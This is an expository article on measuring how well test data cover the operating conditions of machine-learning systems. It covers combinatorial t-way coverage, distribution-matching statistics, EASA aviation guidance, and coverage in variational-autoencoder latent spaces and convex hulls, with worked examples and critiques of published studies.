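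Experts write rules to exclude impossible combinations. In a small example, Cheng and colleagues describe road images by six conditions: the weather (three values), whether the road is straight or curved, whether it has one or two lanes in the direction of travel, which lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. One rule excludes a car in the second lane of a one-lane road, which removes one of the 70 pairs of values and 24 of the 96 combinations of all six conditions. The researchers started with five images and used a driving simulator to add six more. Together, the 11 images cover all 69 possible pairs but at most 11 of the 72 possible full combinations.

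With many rules, the combinations that remain possible may not be obvious. A pair remains possible if at least one full situation containing it satisfies every rule, and software can check this for each pair. Counting all the full situations that satisfy the rules is a much harder computation, which is another reason to work with pairs or triples.

Exclusions can also rest on physics. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* applies them to a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. It divides the altitude difference between two aircraft into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 combinations. It requires coverage of all these combinations, not just pairs of values, unless they are physically impossible. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200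 feet per minute, or about 533 feet in ten seconds. If the other aircraft is flying level 1,000 feet above and the two will be closest in ten seconds, they can't come within 100 feet of each other's altitude, so that combination is excluded.

These exclusions, together with one for aircraft that are moving apart vertically, left 76,416 combinations. The existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered 6,455 combinations on the original list and 2,001 on the shorter one. Coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62% because the exclusions removed more than two thirds of the combinations in the data. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is more debatable than excluding gaps too large to close. A wrong warning could turn these aircraft towards each other, and the shorter list no longer requires testing whether the system gives one.

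### Comparing two data sets

In practice, testers often want to compare a test set with another data set, such as the training data or recordings from a new city. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure for this purpose. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as the set difference of the two lists of combinations:

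set-difference coverage of B against A = combinations in B but not in A / combinations in B

A value of 0 means that A contains every combination found in B, and 1 means that A contains none of them. Lower values are better, unlike with ordinary coverage.

Suppose test set A has images of a dry, calm day, a rainy, calm day and a dry, calm night. Set B, recorded in a city where the manufacturer wants to sell the car, has a dry, calm day, a rainy, calm night and a rainy, windy day. A contains seven pairs of values and B contains nine. Three of B's pairs (rain at night, rain with wind, and wind by day) are missing from A, so the score for B against A is 3/9, or 33%. In the other direction, only one of A's pairs (dry at night) is missing from B, so the score is 1/7, or 14%. The order matters because the manufacturer wants to know whether the old tests cover the new city, and a city with less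 varied weather would need fewer new tests.

Lanus and Freeman describe a real case of this asymmetry. A model trained on images of aircraft in Southern California performed worse in Northern California, while a model trained in the north performed no worse in the south. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images covered of the northern ones. This fits the idea behind the measure, but one pair of regions can't establish that set-difference coverage predicts error.

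Cody and colleagues also use the comparison to sort individual images. They call an image "not covered" if any of its pairs is missing from the training data, and suggest testing the model separately on such images. Testers could sort new recordings the same way to decide which to label first.

The set difference is practical because nobody has to decide which combinations are impossible. Its denominator includes only those that occurred in B. But it does not detect combinations missing from both data sets. If neither the test set nor the recordings include fog at dusk, the score can still be a perfect 0.

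The Virginia Tech group behind much of this work has since built its measures into CODEX, a Python package released in October 2024. CODEX works on tables of labels and can also accept a model's performance as input, according to the page *Research, Tools, and Publications*. The group's publication list, *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation*, includes 2025 papers that apply combinatorial methods to bias in facial recognition data and to the robustness of language models.

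### Continuous attributes

All the measures so far require testers to divide continuous attributes, such as visibility, into bins, and the position of the cuts affects the result. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres. With a cut at that point, an image with a visibility of 990 metres belongs in a different bin from one with 1,010 metres, but in the same bin as one with 50 metres. A test set whose foggy images all have a visibility of about 900 metres would count as covering fog. Narrower bins would show that denser fog is missing, but they multiply the number of combinations.

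Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, avoid bins. They rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1 and treat every example as a point in the resulting space. Any location in the space counts as covered if at least m examples lie within a distance r of it. In two dimensions, with a circle of radius r around each example, the uncovered region is everything that lies inside fewer than m circles. If r were small enough, dense fog would count as uncovered however many images of light fog the test set had.

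Testers have to choose both m and r. For m, Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30, a statistical rule of thumb. For r, they propose finding the size of neighbourhood that would contain m examples if the data were spread evenly, then enlarging it, for example to twice that volume. With 10,000 examples and m = 30, the enlarged neighbourhood would fill 2 × 30/10,000, or 0.6%, of the space. With two attributes, its radius is 0.04, so neighbouring images are very similar. With ten attributes, the radius is 0.55, and two images could count as neighbours even if one had almost no light and the other more than half the maximum. The method therefore suits a few attributes at a time.

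Asudeh and colleagues also suggest increasing r until only a chosen share of the space, such as 10%, remains uncovered. This is a good way to find the emptiest part of a data set, but it can't serve as a pass mark because every data set would have the same score. Stefani and colleagues note that a related measure, which uses the volume of spheres drawn around the examples, can exceed 100% if the radius is too large.

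Asudeh and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether a point in a picture belonged to a cat or to the background, but left out all the training points from a patch that included one of the cat's ears. The best classifier had an F1 of 95% overall but 62% in the patch, because its boundary ran straight past the ear. The gap disappeared when they put the points back. But they point out that a patch in the middle of the cat's body might have caused no trouble, since everything around it belonged to the cat. A model may be wrong in an uncovered region, and testers can't tell from the inputs alone whether the region resembles the ear or the body.

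### Single examples, wrong labels and missing attributes

In its simplest form, t-way coverage requires only one example of each combination. This makes sense for much ordinary software because many software faults are deterministic, so a combination that triggers one needs to appear in the tests only once, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*. But a machine learning detector may find one pedestrian on a rainy night and miss the next. A model also learns from repetition, so a single training example of a combination may have no effect on its behaviour.

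Lanus, Lee and colleagues therefore measure how often each combination appears in the training data. In a pilot study with one data set and several older types of model, they found that uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and that adding more data did not always help. The study did not produce a simple rule for how many examples a combination needs.

Labels are another source of error. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the correct answers needed to test a model as costly and labour-intensive to obtain, and condition labels add to that cost. Labelling 20,000 images for twenty attributes takes 400,000 labels, though a camera's clock and weather records can supply some of them. Many labels may also be missing. The BDD100K counts add up to 99,782 images by time of day but only 88,376 by weather, so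 more than 11,000 images have no weather value in those counts. If 2% of them show fog, the collection has more than twice the 181 foggy images listed.

Wrong labels tend to raise a coverage score. Suppose a test set has 500 images of calm, rainy nights and none of windy, rainy nights. If labellers mistakenly record wind in 1% of calm images, about five of the 500 will be labelled as windy, rainy nights. The chance of at least one such mistake is over 99%, and one is enough for the combination to count as covered. The mistakes hardly ever make a covered combination count as missing, because hundreds of images are still labelled as calm, rainy nights. Testers can guard against this by checking the images themselves wherever a combination has only a few.

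The score also depends on which attributes are listed. Cody and colleagues rotated images of handwritten digits and compared them with the upright images used for training. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its position in a latent space. In early experiments without the latent-space position, coverage had no relationship to the model's errors. Rotation hardly changes the other three attributes, so a digit lying on its side had the same labels as an upright one and looked fully covered.

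Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find out which attributes matter. Their method removes one combination at a time from the training data, trains a new model each time, and compares that model's performance on test examples with and without the combination. For satellite images of aircraft, the resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall. The season affected only recall, and the maximum angle of the camera affected neither. Testing every pair of values from different attributes in a list of 20 three-valued attributes would require 1,710 models. The method can also only test attributes that somebody has already labelled.

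The score can't show that an unlisted attribute is missing, and adding that attribute can change the score sharply. If the testers add fog to rain, night and wind as a fourth yes-or-no attribute, the number of pairs rises from 12 to 24. The same four images cover 18 of them, so the score drops from 100% to 75%. A railway data set scored 99.71% although its labels did not include fog.

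## Checking that test data follow the operating distribution

A t-way coverage score depends on whether each combination of conditions occurs in a test set, but not on how often. A test set can therefore have full coverage and still give a misleading average score if it isn't also representative.

To check representativeness, testers need a target distribution that specifies how often each value should occur, not just a list of conditions. A reliable target is useful even when the data don't match it, because testers need it to reweight the results.

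### Where the target comes from

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published an order of preference for the sources engineers use to set each parameter's target. Real-world data come first, followed by data from a reference simulation, then an assumption based on physics, and then expert knowledge or industry standards. If none of these is available, engineers should flag the parameter as undefined and investigate further. They should also record the source and reasoning behind each target so that a reviewer can challenge it.

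Real-world driving data cover only the times and places in which someone recorded them, and a car that isn't on sale yet has no operating history. Such data also give imprecise estimates of how often rare conditions occur. If 10,000 random images include ten of fog at dusk, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If testers take the target distribution and the test set from the same recordings, the two will match even if neither resembles the roads where customers will drive.

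Simulation has a similar problem, since the frequencies in simulated data depend on chosen settings. Physics can provide a firmer basis for the expected distribution. When two aircraft approach each other at steady speeds, the time left until their closest approach falls by one second every second. A simulator that records at a fixed rate therefore stores as many rows with 50 seconds left as with five, so Stefani and colleagues assume a uniform distribution for this parameter. The assumption is weaker once an aircraft manoeuvres. The uniform distribution also reflects the recording procedure more than the traffic, so data that match it are poor evidence that the simulated encounters are typical.

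The researchers use expert knowledge to choose the target distribution for an aircraft's vertical speed. They assume a normal distribution (a bell curve) because aircraft mostly fly at or near stable climb or descent rates and rarely at extreme ones. An expert who has already seen the data might unintentionally choose a target that fits the data. EASA tells applicants to set requirements for their statistical methods in advance, to avoid "a posteriori justification or confirmation bias", and it makes sense to set targets in advance for the same reason.

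### Three measures of mismatch

Testers divide a parameter's range into bins and compare each bin's share of the test set, qᵢ, with its target share, pᵢ. In a test set of n examples, the expected number in a bin is npᵢ. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each relative to the expected number:

χ² = Σ (observed number − npᵢ)² / npᵢ

If the examples are independent draws from the target distribution, χ² on average equals the number of bins minus one. Testers conventionally reject the hypothesis that the test set matches the target if χ² exceeds a value that such draws would exceed only 5% of the time. With two bins, that value is 3.84. The test becomes unreliable if the expected number of images in any bin is below about five, so a condition with a target share of 0.1% needs a test set of at least 5,000 images.

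With very large data sets, the test has the opposite problem. Suppose the target share of rain is 10% and the test set's share is 10.2%, a difference too small to matter:

| Images | χ² | Result of the test | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.44 | Match accepted | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | Match rejected | 0.007 |
| 1,970,000 | 88 | Match rejected | 0.007 |

If the share of examples in each category stays the same, χ² grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. Real test sets rarely match a target exactly, so with enough examples the χ² test rejects almost all of them. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether the difference is large, which is what testers want to know. Stefani and colleagues note that an earlier study by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had found that such tests could reject data that visibly matched their target.

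Cramér's V, the last column of the table, removes the growth with n:

V = √(χ² / n) = √( Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares by their ratio:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is zero for a perfect match and has no upper limit. It rises most when values that are common in the target are scarce in the data. If a bin is empty, qᵢ is zero and D is infinite, so Stefani and colleagues replace the zero with 0.000001.

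EASA sets no thresholds for either measure. Stefani and colleagues propose these, as engineering guidance:

| Rating | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

Neither measure is good at detecting that a rare condition is missing. For example, fog at dusk might have a target share of 0.1% and be absent from the test set. A comparison with two bins (fog at dusk and everything else) then gives a V of 0.03 and a D of 0.006, both "excellent". With a target share of 1%, V is 0.10 and D is 0.08, both "good". D also depends on the value that replaces zero. If that value were a thousand times smaller, D in the second case would be 0.15, or "moderate". Stefani and colleagues avoid these problems by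 requiring every bin to contain at least one example before they consider either measure.

### The collision avoidance study

The team tried the method on two systems of neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. One advises pilots to climb or descend, and the other gives horizontal advice. For each system, they had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of near collisions. They compared eight parameters with targets based on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, because representative traffic data can take a long time to obtain. Five of the results were:

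| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
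| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The chi-squared test rejected every parameter, including the time to closest approach, which fits its target almost perfectly. That parameter and the three not shown had no empty bins and were "excellent" on both measures. The other four had empty bins, so they fail the study's criterion regardless of their D and V values.

Test data can fill most bins without following the operating distribution. For relative altitude, the height difference between the two aircraft, the data reach almost 90% of the bins, but most rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads across 2,800 feet in either direction. The data fail on D but match the target well on V. Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the empty bins, which raise D sharply and affect V less.

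Judging by the published figures, the more likely explanation is that the researchers divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, as well as by n, when they calculated V. Their discussion describes V that way, although their formula leaves out the extra division. V for the time to closest approach is 0.0013, so by the formula above, χ² = nV² = 1,970,000 × 0.0013², or about 3.3. With 100 bins, the test rejects a match only if χ² exceeds about 123, so this parameter should have passed easily, but the study reports that it failed by a wide margin.

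If so, the formula would give a V of 0.17 × √99, or about 1.7, for relative altitude, far above the failure threshold of 0.40. That threshold comes from a convention for the version without the extra division, so both measures probably show that the altitude data don't match the target. The exact number of bins is uncertain, because 100 bins can't be 89.65% full, but any number near 100 gives the same result.

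A data set may fail the check because the target distribution is wrong, not the data. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate near small altitude differences, so their broad bell curve may describe the traffic less well than the simulations do. They suggest replacing it with a distribution derived from surveillance records of real flights. Until somebody does that, a failing score shows that the data differ from the expert's distribution, but not which of the two is wrong.

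In the simulations, the aircraft automatically followed the system's advice from about 30 seconds before the closest approach. The distribution of vertical speeds therefore depends partly on the system under test, and a new version that advised gentler climbs would change its own operating distribution.

### Rows from the same encounter

Each simulated encounter began about 55 seconds before the closest approach and produced a series of rows, most of them very similar to the row before. If each encounter produced 500 rows, the 1.97 million rows would come from about 3,900 encounters. Two aircraft may keep nearly the same relative heading for much of an encounter, so the effective sample size for that parameter could be closer to 3,900 than to 1.97 million.

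This affects V as well as the chi-squared test. If the encounters were a random sample from the target and each kept a single heading throughout, chance variation between 3,900 encounters would give a V of about 0.16 with 100 bins, compared with 0.007 for 1.97 million independent rows. Dividing χ² by n doesn't correct for this, because n counts rows rather than encounters. The time to closest approach is an exception, since each encounter runs through its values evenly.

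EASA's definition of representativeness includes independent sampling as well as "the right distribution". For safety-related applications, the agency also wants the test set to share no data points with the training or validation data. But a developer could meet this condition and still put consecutive rows from the same encounter in the training and test sets. Keeping each encounter entirely in one set is safer. Stefani and colleagues assumed without checking that their data sets were independent of one another.

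### Matching parameters separately

The study compares each parameter with its own target. A test set can pass every such comparison and still lack an important combination. Suppose half of a car's driving is in rain and half is at night, independently of each other, and the test set contains only rainy days and dry nights:

| Condition | Share of operation | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 25% | 0% |
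| Rainy day | 25% | 50% |
| Dry night | 25% | 50% |
| Rainy night | 25% | 0% |

Half the test images show rain and half show night, so D and V are zero for both features. But for the four combinations of these features, D is 5.9 and V is 1, so the test data clearly fail both checks.

Pairwise coverage, which EASA also anticipates, would reveal the missing rainy nights, but a few images are enough to satisfy it. A test set with 4,990 rainy days, 4,990 dry nights, ten dry days and ten rainy nights covers every pair and still matches both proportions exactly. If each image has one pedestrian, and the detector misses 40% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 5% otherwise, it will miss about 5% in the test set and 14% on the road.

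Combinations of values also matter in collision avoidance. An altitude difference of 100 feet is far more urgent with five seconds left than with 40, and separate checks on altitude and time can't show how many rows have both a small difference and little time. Stefani and colleagues don't study the joint distribution, except for pairwise coverage, which they handle separately.

Testers could set a target for each pair of parameters, but they might still miss combinations of three. Suppose rain, night and wind each occur half the time, independently. Equal numbers of the four images used earlier to illustrate pairwise coverage would then match the target for every pair exactly, without including a windy, rainy night. Targets for larger combinations also require far more data. Three parameters with 100 bins each have a million joint bins, so 1.97 million rows would average about two per bin,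 fewer than the five required for the chi-squared test. Experts who can only guess how often one condition occurs will find it even harder to estimate how often three occur together.

### What European aviation guidance requires

In the current final version of its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA says that applicants should review their data for completeness against their requirements and the ODD. One method it suggests is to divide the input space into boxes according to the operating parameters and count the data points in each. The size of the boxes depends on the detail each parameter requires, but EASA does not specify how many points a box needs. It expects the assessment to require extensive expert judgement, case by case, and names the lack of reliable information about distributions within the ODD as a major difficulty.

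To check representativeness, the agency suggests chi-squared and similar tests for parameters such as altitude or time of day, and for simple image features such as brightness. It warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can specify every possible background. Another option is a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the operating distribution. Applicants would have to show that the estimate is high for data sets from that distribution and low for others. They wouldn't need to label the images, but they would have to choose a statistical significance level.

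One of the suggested completeness checks conflicts with representativeness. A test set that follows the operating distribution will have clusters wherever that distribution does. The check, however, is to reduce the data to two or three dimensions, plot them, and see whether the points fill the plot evenly, with clusters and empty spaces as possible signs of a problem.

EASA also wants systems in use to monitor whether their inputs stay within the ODD, in distribution as well as range. Records from this monitoring could eventually replace expert guesses about the target distribution, but they would come too late for the first approval.

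EASA expected a research project it had commissioned to supply more definite criteria. The MLEAP Consortium, made up of Airbus Protect and two partners, drew on more than 80 references for *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) and tested methods on aviation tasks that included damage inspection and collision avoidance for drones. Most of the methods did not measure completeness or representativeness directly. The consortium found the methods useful for structuring an assessment, but called the information from all of them "fuzzy" and said it needed rigorous expert analysis. Slides about the project on EASA's website mention a "notable lack of tools" for the purpose. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still found no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

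In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments on that proposal closed in March and had still not been answered in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. In the meantime, applicants have to choose their own bins, targets and thresholds, and justify them to the agency.

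## Coverage in a learned map of the inputs

A list of operating conditions leaves out whatever nobody thought to label, such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Testers can instead train a neural network to find the main ways a collection of images varies, then measure coverage over the features it learns.

This can work because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Each image in dSprites, a collection of white shapes on black backgrounds, has 4,096 pixels, but five features determine them all: the shape's type, size, rotation, horizontal position, and vertical position. According to the manifold hypothesis, images of the real world also lie close to a surface with few dimensions inside the space of possible images. For street scenes, nobody knows what those dimensions are or how many there are.

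### How a variational autoencoder places an image

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train them together, without labels, to make the rebuilt image as similar as possible to the original. The list is too short to record every pixel, so training favours numbers that capture the largest differences between images.

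In an ordinary autoencoder, these numbers can form any pattern, so testers don't know where to expect images and can't say how much of the space is empty. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a more predictable layout. For each dimension, its encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training adds a penalty if they differ from 0 and 1. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which testers also use to compare data with a target distribution. For one image and one dimension, it is

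penalty = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An image with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8. Training therefore moves images away from zero only when that improves the rebuilt images enough to offset the larger penalty. Testers use the values of μ as the image's coordinates. Similar images usually end up close together, and the coordinates in each dimension roughly follow a standard normal distribution.

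### Input Distribution Coverage, step by step

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, combine a VAE with t-way coverage. Their method has six steps:

1. Filter out unrealistic inputs. The detector they mainly use trains the encoder a little further on the image in question. If the VAE's fit to the image improves a lot, the image was unlike the training data, and the testers discard it.
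2. Encode each remaining image as a list of coordinates.
3. Drop the dimensions that carry no information. These have an average penalty close to zero (below 0.01 in the study), because the encoder gives almost the same output for every image. One VAE for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had 64 dimensions, of which only 11 were useful.
4. Keep a chosen share of the probability mass, such as 99.99%. Few images are average in every dimension at once, and few are extremely far from average, so most lie in a shell around the centre of the map. With five dimensions, the shell extends from 0.25 to 5.22 units from the centre. Testers ignore images outside it.
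5. Cut each dimension into equally likely intervals. For four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
6. Count the t-way combinations of intervals that contain an image, and divide by the number of possible combinations.

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with four dSprites images and t = 1. The filter removes one image because it is entirely black. The VAE has five useful dimensions with four intervals each, giving 20 intervals to cover. The remaining three images could cover up to 15, but they share some intervals and cover only 11 of the 20 (55%). Two more images in the right places would cover the other nine. The decoder can produce such images, and *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) turns this idea into a method for generating tests.

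The fourth step is also meant to remove impossible combinations from the total, but it removes none with the settings used in most of the experiments (t = 3 and 20 intervals). The outermost intervals begin 1.64 units from zero, so a combination of three of them begins 2.85 units from the centre, well inside the shell's outer edge. Yet Dola and colleagues found impossible combinations in one map of clothing images, where some intervals of one dimension were always empty, so no test set could reach 100%.

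The method takes about three hours for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the filter accounts for over 99% of that time. A faster filter reduced the total to 15 minutes.

### Varied images against similar ones

Because the features of dSprites are known, Dola and colleagues could check whether the score responds to variety. They began with images that had only some values of one feature, such as two of the six sizes. They then added either images with a new value or many more images with the old values, and compared the scores. With two sizes, 3-way coverage was 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%.

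The researchers repeated this for all five features with 30 trained VAEs. In 585 of the 750 comparisons made before the score levelled off, adding varied images raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many similar ones.

Rotation was the exception, because images with new rotations didn't raise the score more than extra images with old ones. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so dSprites' 40 rotation values yield only ten different pictures of a square. Dola and colleagues suspect that this explains the result. If they are right, the learned map represented the pictures better than the list of named features did.

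These results depend on the training data. The researchers trained each VAE on images with every size, shape, rotation and position, so the map covered the values missing from the smaller test sets. The experiment shows that the score can detect a gap in the test data if the training data don't have the same gap.

### What a low score means

For the other experiments, Dola and colleagues wanted a coverage measure that wouldn't reach its maximum too soon. Pair coverage did, so they used triples. They tried between 5 and 25 intervals per dimension and chose 20, because the standard test sets of 10,000 images then had coverage of at most 80%. Since they chose this setting to get that result, the result isn't evidence that the test sets have gaps.

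A simple calculation, which is not in their study, gives the score to expect from a test set that is a perfect random sample. Suppose the dimensions are independent and the intervals equally likely. Any three dimensions then have 20³ = 8,000 cells, and each image falls into one of them. A given cell is still empty after n images with probability (1 − 1/8,000)ⁿ, so

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/8,000)ⁿ

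For 10,000 images, this is 71%. The result is the same for every set of three dimensions, so it doesn't depend on how many dimensions the map has. It does depend heavily on the number of intervals:

| Intervals per dimension | Cells in three dimensions | Expected 3-way coverage with 10,000 random images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 3,375 | 95% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 71% |
| 25 | 15,625 | 47% |

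With 20 intervals, it would take about 24,000 random images to reach 95% coverage. If some cells are more likely than others, random images fill even fewer of them on average, so testers should expect at most 71% from 10,000 random images. In one of the study's maps, the standard test set of handwritten digits scored 59%. The 12-point shortfall could come from gaps in the test set, or from a map whose dimensions aren't independent or whose intervals aren't equally likely.

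The choice of map affects the score. When Dola and colleagues measured the same test images with four VAEs per data set, the VAE whose coordinates came closest to a standard normal distribution always gave the highest coverage. They recommend such VAEs because these make the measure more sensitive. But developers could raise their score by switching VAEs, without adding any tests.

Coverage also depends on the number of images, which complicates two of the study's other results. In one experiment, the researchers separated the digits that tilt left from those that tilt right. Coverage fell from 59% for the full test set to 36% and 33% for the two parts, which the researchers attribute to the loss of variety. But each part also had fewer images. In the idealised calculation, halving the test set at random lowers coverage from 71% to 46%, a relative drop of about a third. The relative drops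 for the tilted sets were 39% and 45%. If the two sets were about equal in size, most of the drop may have had nothing to do with tilt. Comparing them with random halves of the test set would show whether that is the case.

Another experiment added batches of 1,000 artificially altered images to the standard test sets. Coverage rose by more than 1% in 20 of 25 cases, more often than two rival measures based on the tested network's neurons did. However, in the idealised case, adding 1,000 ordinary images would raise coverage from 71% to about 75%. A rise of 1% is therefore weak evidence that the altered images add anything new.

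### Coverage and the number of failures

Dola and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of failures a test set reveals, but the way they built the test sets made a high correlation almost inevitable. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, repeat the claim that the measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

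They divided one dimension of the map into intervals and built twenty test sets from it. The first set contained the images from the first interval, and each later set added the images from the next interval to all the earlier ones, until the twentieth contained every image. Adding tests can't reduce the number of failures found. It can't reduce coverage either, a property that Kim and colleagues consider essential to any coverage measure. If two quantities rise at every step, their rank correlation is 1 even if they are otherwise unrelated.

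One digit classifier in the study made 147 errors on 10,000 images. If those errors were scattered at random, each interval would add about 500 images and seven failures. Coverage and failures would then rise together even though an image's position was unrelated to its chance of failing, and the number of tests would predict the number of failures as well as coverage would. The researchers found failures throughout the map. If these are spread evenly, choosing tests by position will find no more of them than choosing at random.

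### Manifold Combination Coverage

A fairer comparison keeps the number of tests the same. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, made one with a related measure developed at the University of Minnesota, Manifold Combination Coverage. It also uses a VAE, but it counts combinations of all the dimensions instead of three at a time. For d dimensions with v intervals each,

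coverage = cells with at least one test image / vᵈ

Byun and colleagues divided each dimension into intervals containing equal shares of the training images, so they didn't have to assume that the coordinates follow a normal distribution exactly. They used seven dimensions with five or six intervals each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A test set of 1,000 images could fill at most 1.3% of the smaller number. This percentage is hard to interpret, but the empty cells can be informative. In a two-dimensional example with handwritten digits, they left out the 2s and 6s on purpose. When they decoded positions in the empty cells, they could see that these digits were missing.

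They also used the cells to select tests. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it fell into an empty cell. They then compared the share of selected images on which a network failed with the share for images chosen at random. There were three networks for each task:

| Task | Random selection | Selection by empty cells |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 11–12% | 7–8% |
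| Recognising objects in CIFAR-10 | 11% | 11–12% |
| Predicting steering angles from dashboard images | 16–17% | 31–65% |

The table omits one published figure for random selection on CIFAR-10, 1.1%, because it looks like a misprint for 11%.

Coverage helped a lot with steering, made no real difference for objects and was worse than chance for digits. Byun and colleagues suggest that it helped with steering because the test drives took place in different conditions from the training drives. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pools for the other two tasks also contained images unlike the training data, including artificially corrupted ones.

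For all nine networks, choosing the images the network was least certain about revealed more failures than any of the coverage measures. Adding a coverage requirement to this method usually made it less effective. But choosing by uncertainty only works if testers have more images than they can label, and it doesn't show whether a finished test set is adequate.

In the steering task, the images selected by empty cells also followed the training distribution of steering angles more closely than random images did. They scored 0.76 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 for random images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A closer match makes a test set more representative only if the training drives resemble customers' future driving.

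### What more dimensions do to coverage

Each extra dimension multiplies the number of cells by the number of intervals. One of Dola and colleagues' maps of CIFAR-10 has 63 useful dimensions, and dividing each into 20 intervals would give about 10⁸² cells. No test set could fill a noticeable fraction of them. Counting triples avoids this problem, but it can't detect gaps that involve four or more dimensions.

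Another approach is to ask whether a new input lies within the convex hull of the existing examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting for an input inside the hull is called interpolation, and predicting for one outside it is called extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this definition is of little use when there are many dimensions. They took 512 features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and selected some of them at random. They then counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images:

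| Features selected | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

An image lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training image in at least one direction, and adding dimensions adds directions in which it can be extreme. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, which shows that keeping new points inside the hull takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples when d is large. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. They conclude that current models nearly always extrapolate, and that extrapolation can't be a sign of poor performance, since the models work well.

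Other researchers reported similar results around the same time. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images, though not very far. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) argues that the same is true in the feature spaces that networks learn. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports significant extrapolation with 64 features.

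In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objects that these studies count too many dimensions. A layer of a network may have 128 units, but if its activations all lie near a curved surface, far fewer numbers can describe them. A house on a curved road can be between its neighbours along the road without being on the straight line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder to reduce the 128 activations to between 2 and 16 dimensions. Four or eight dimensions were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy. With up to eight dimensions, nearly all the test images were in the hull, and with 16, about half were.

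The two sets of measurements agree fairly well. Most images are inside the hull with ten dimensions or fewer, about half with 16, and hardly any with 30. Since the result depends so much on how many dimensions the researchers keep, whether an image falls inside the hull is a poor test of coverage.

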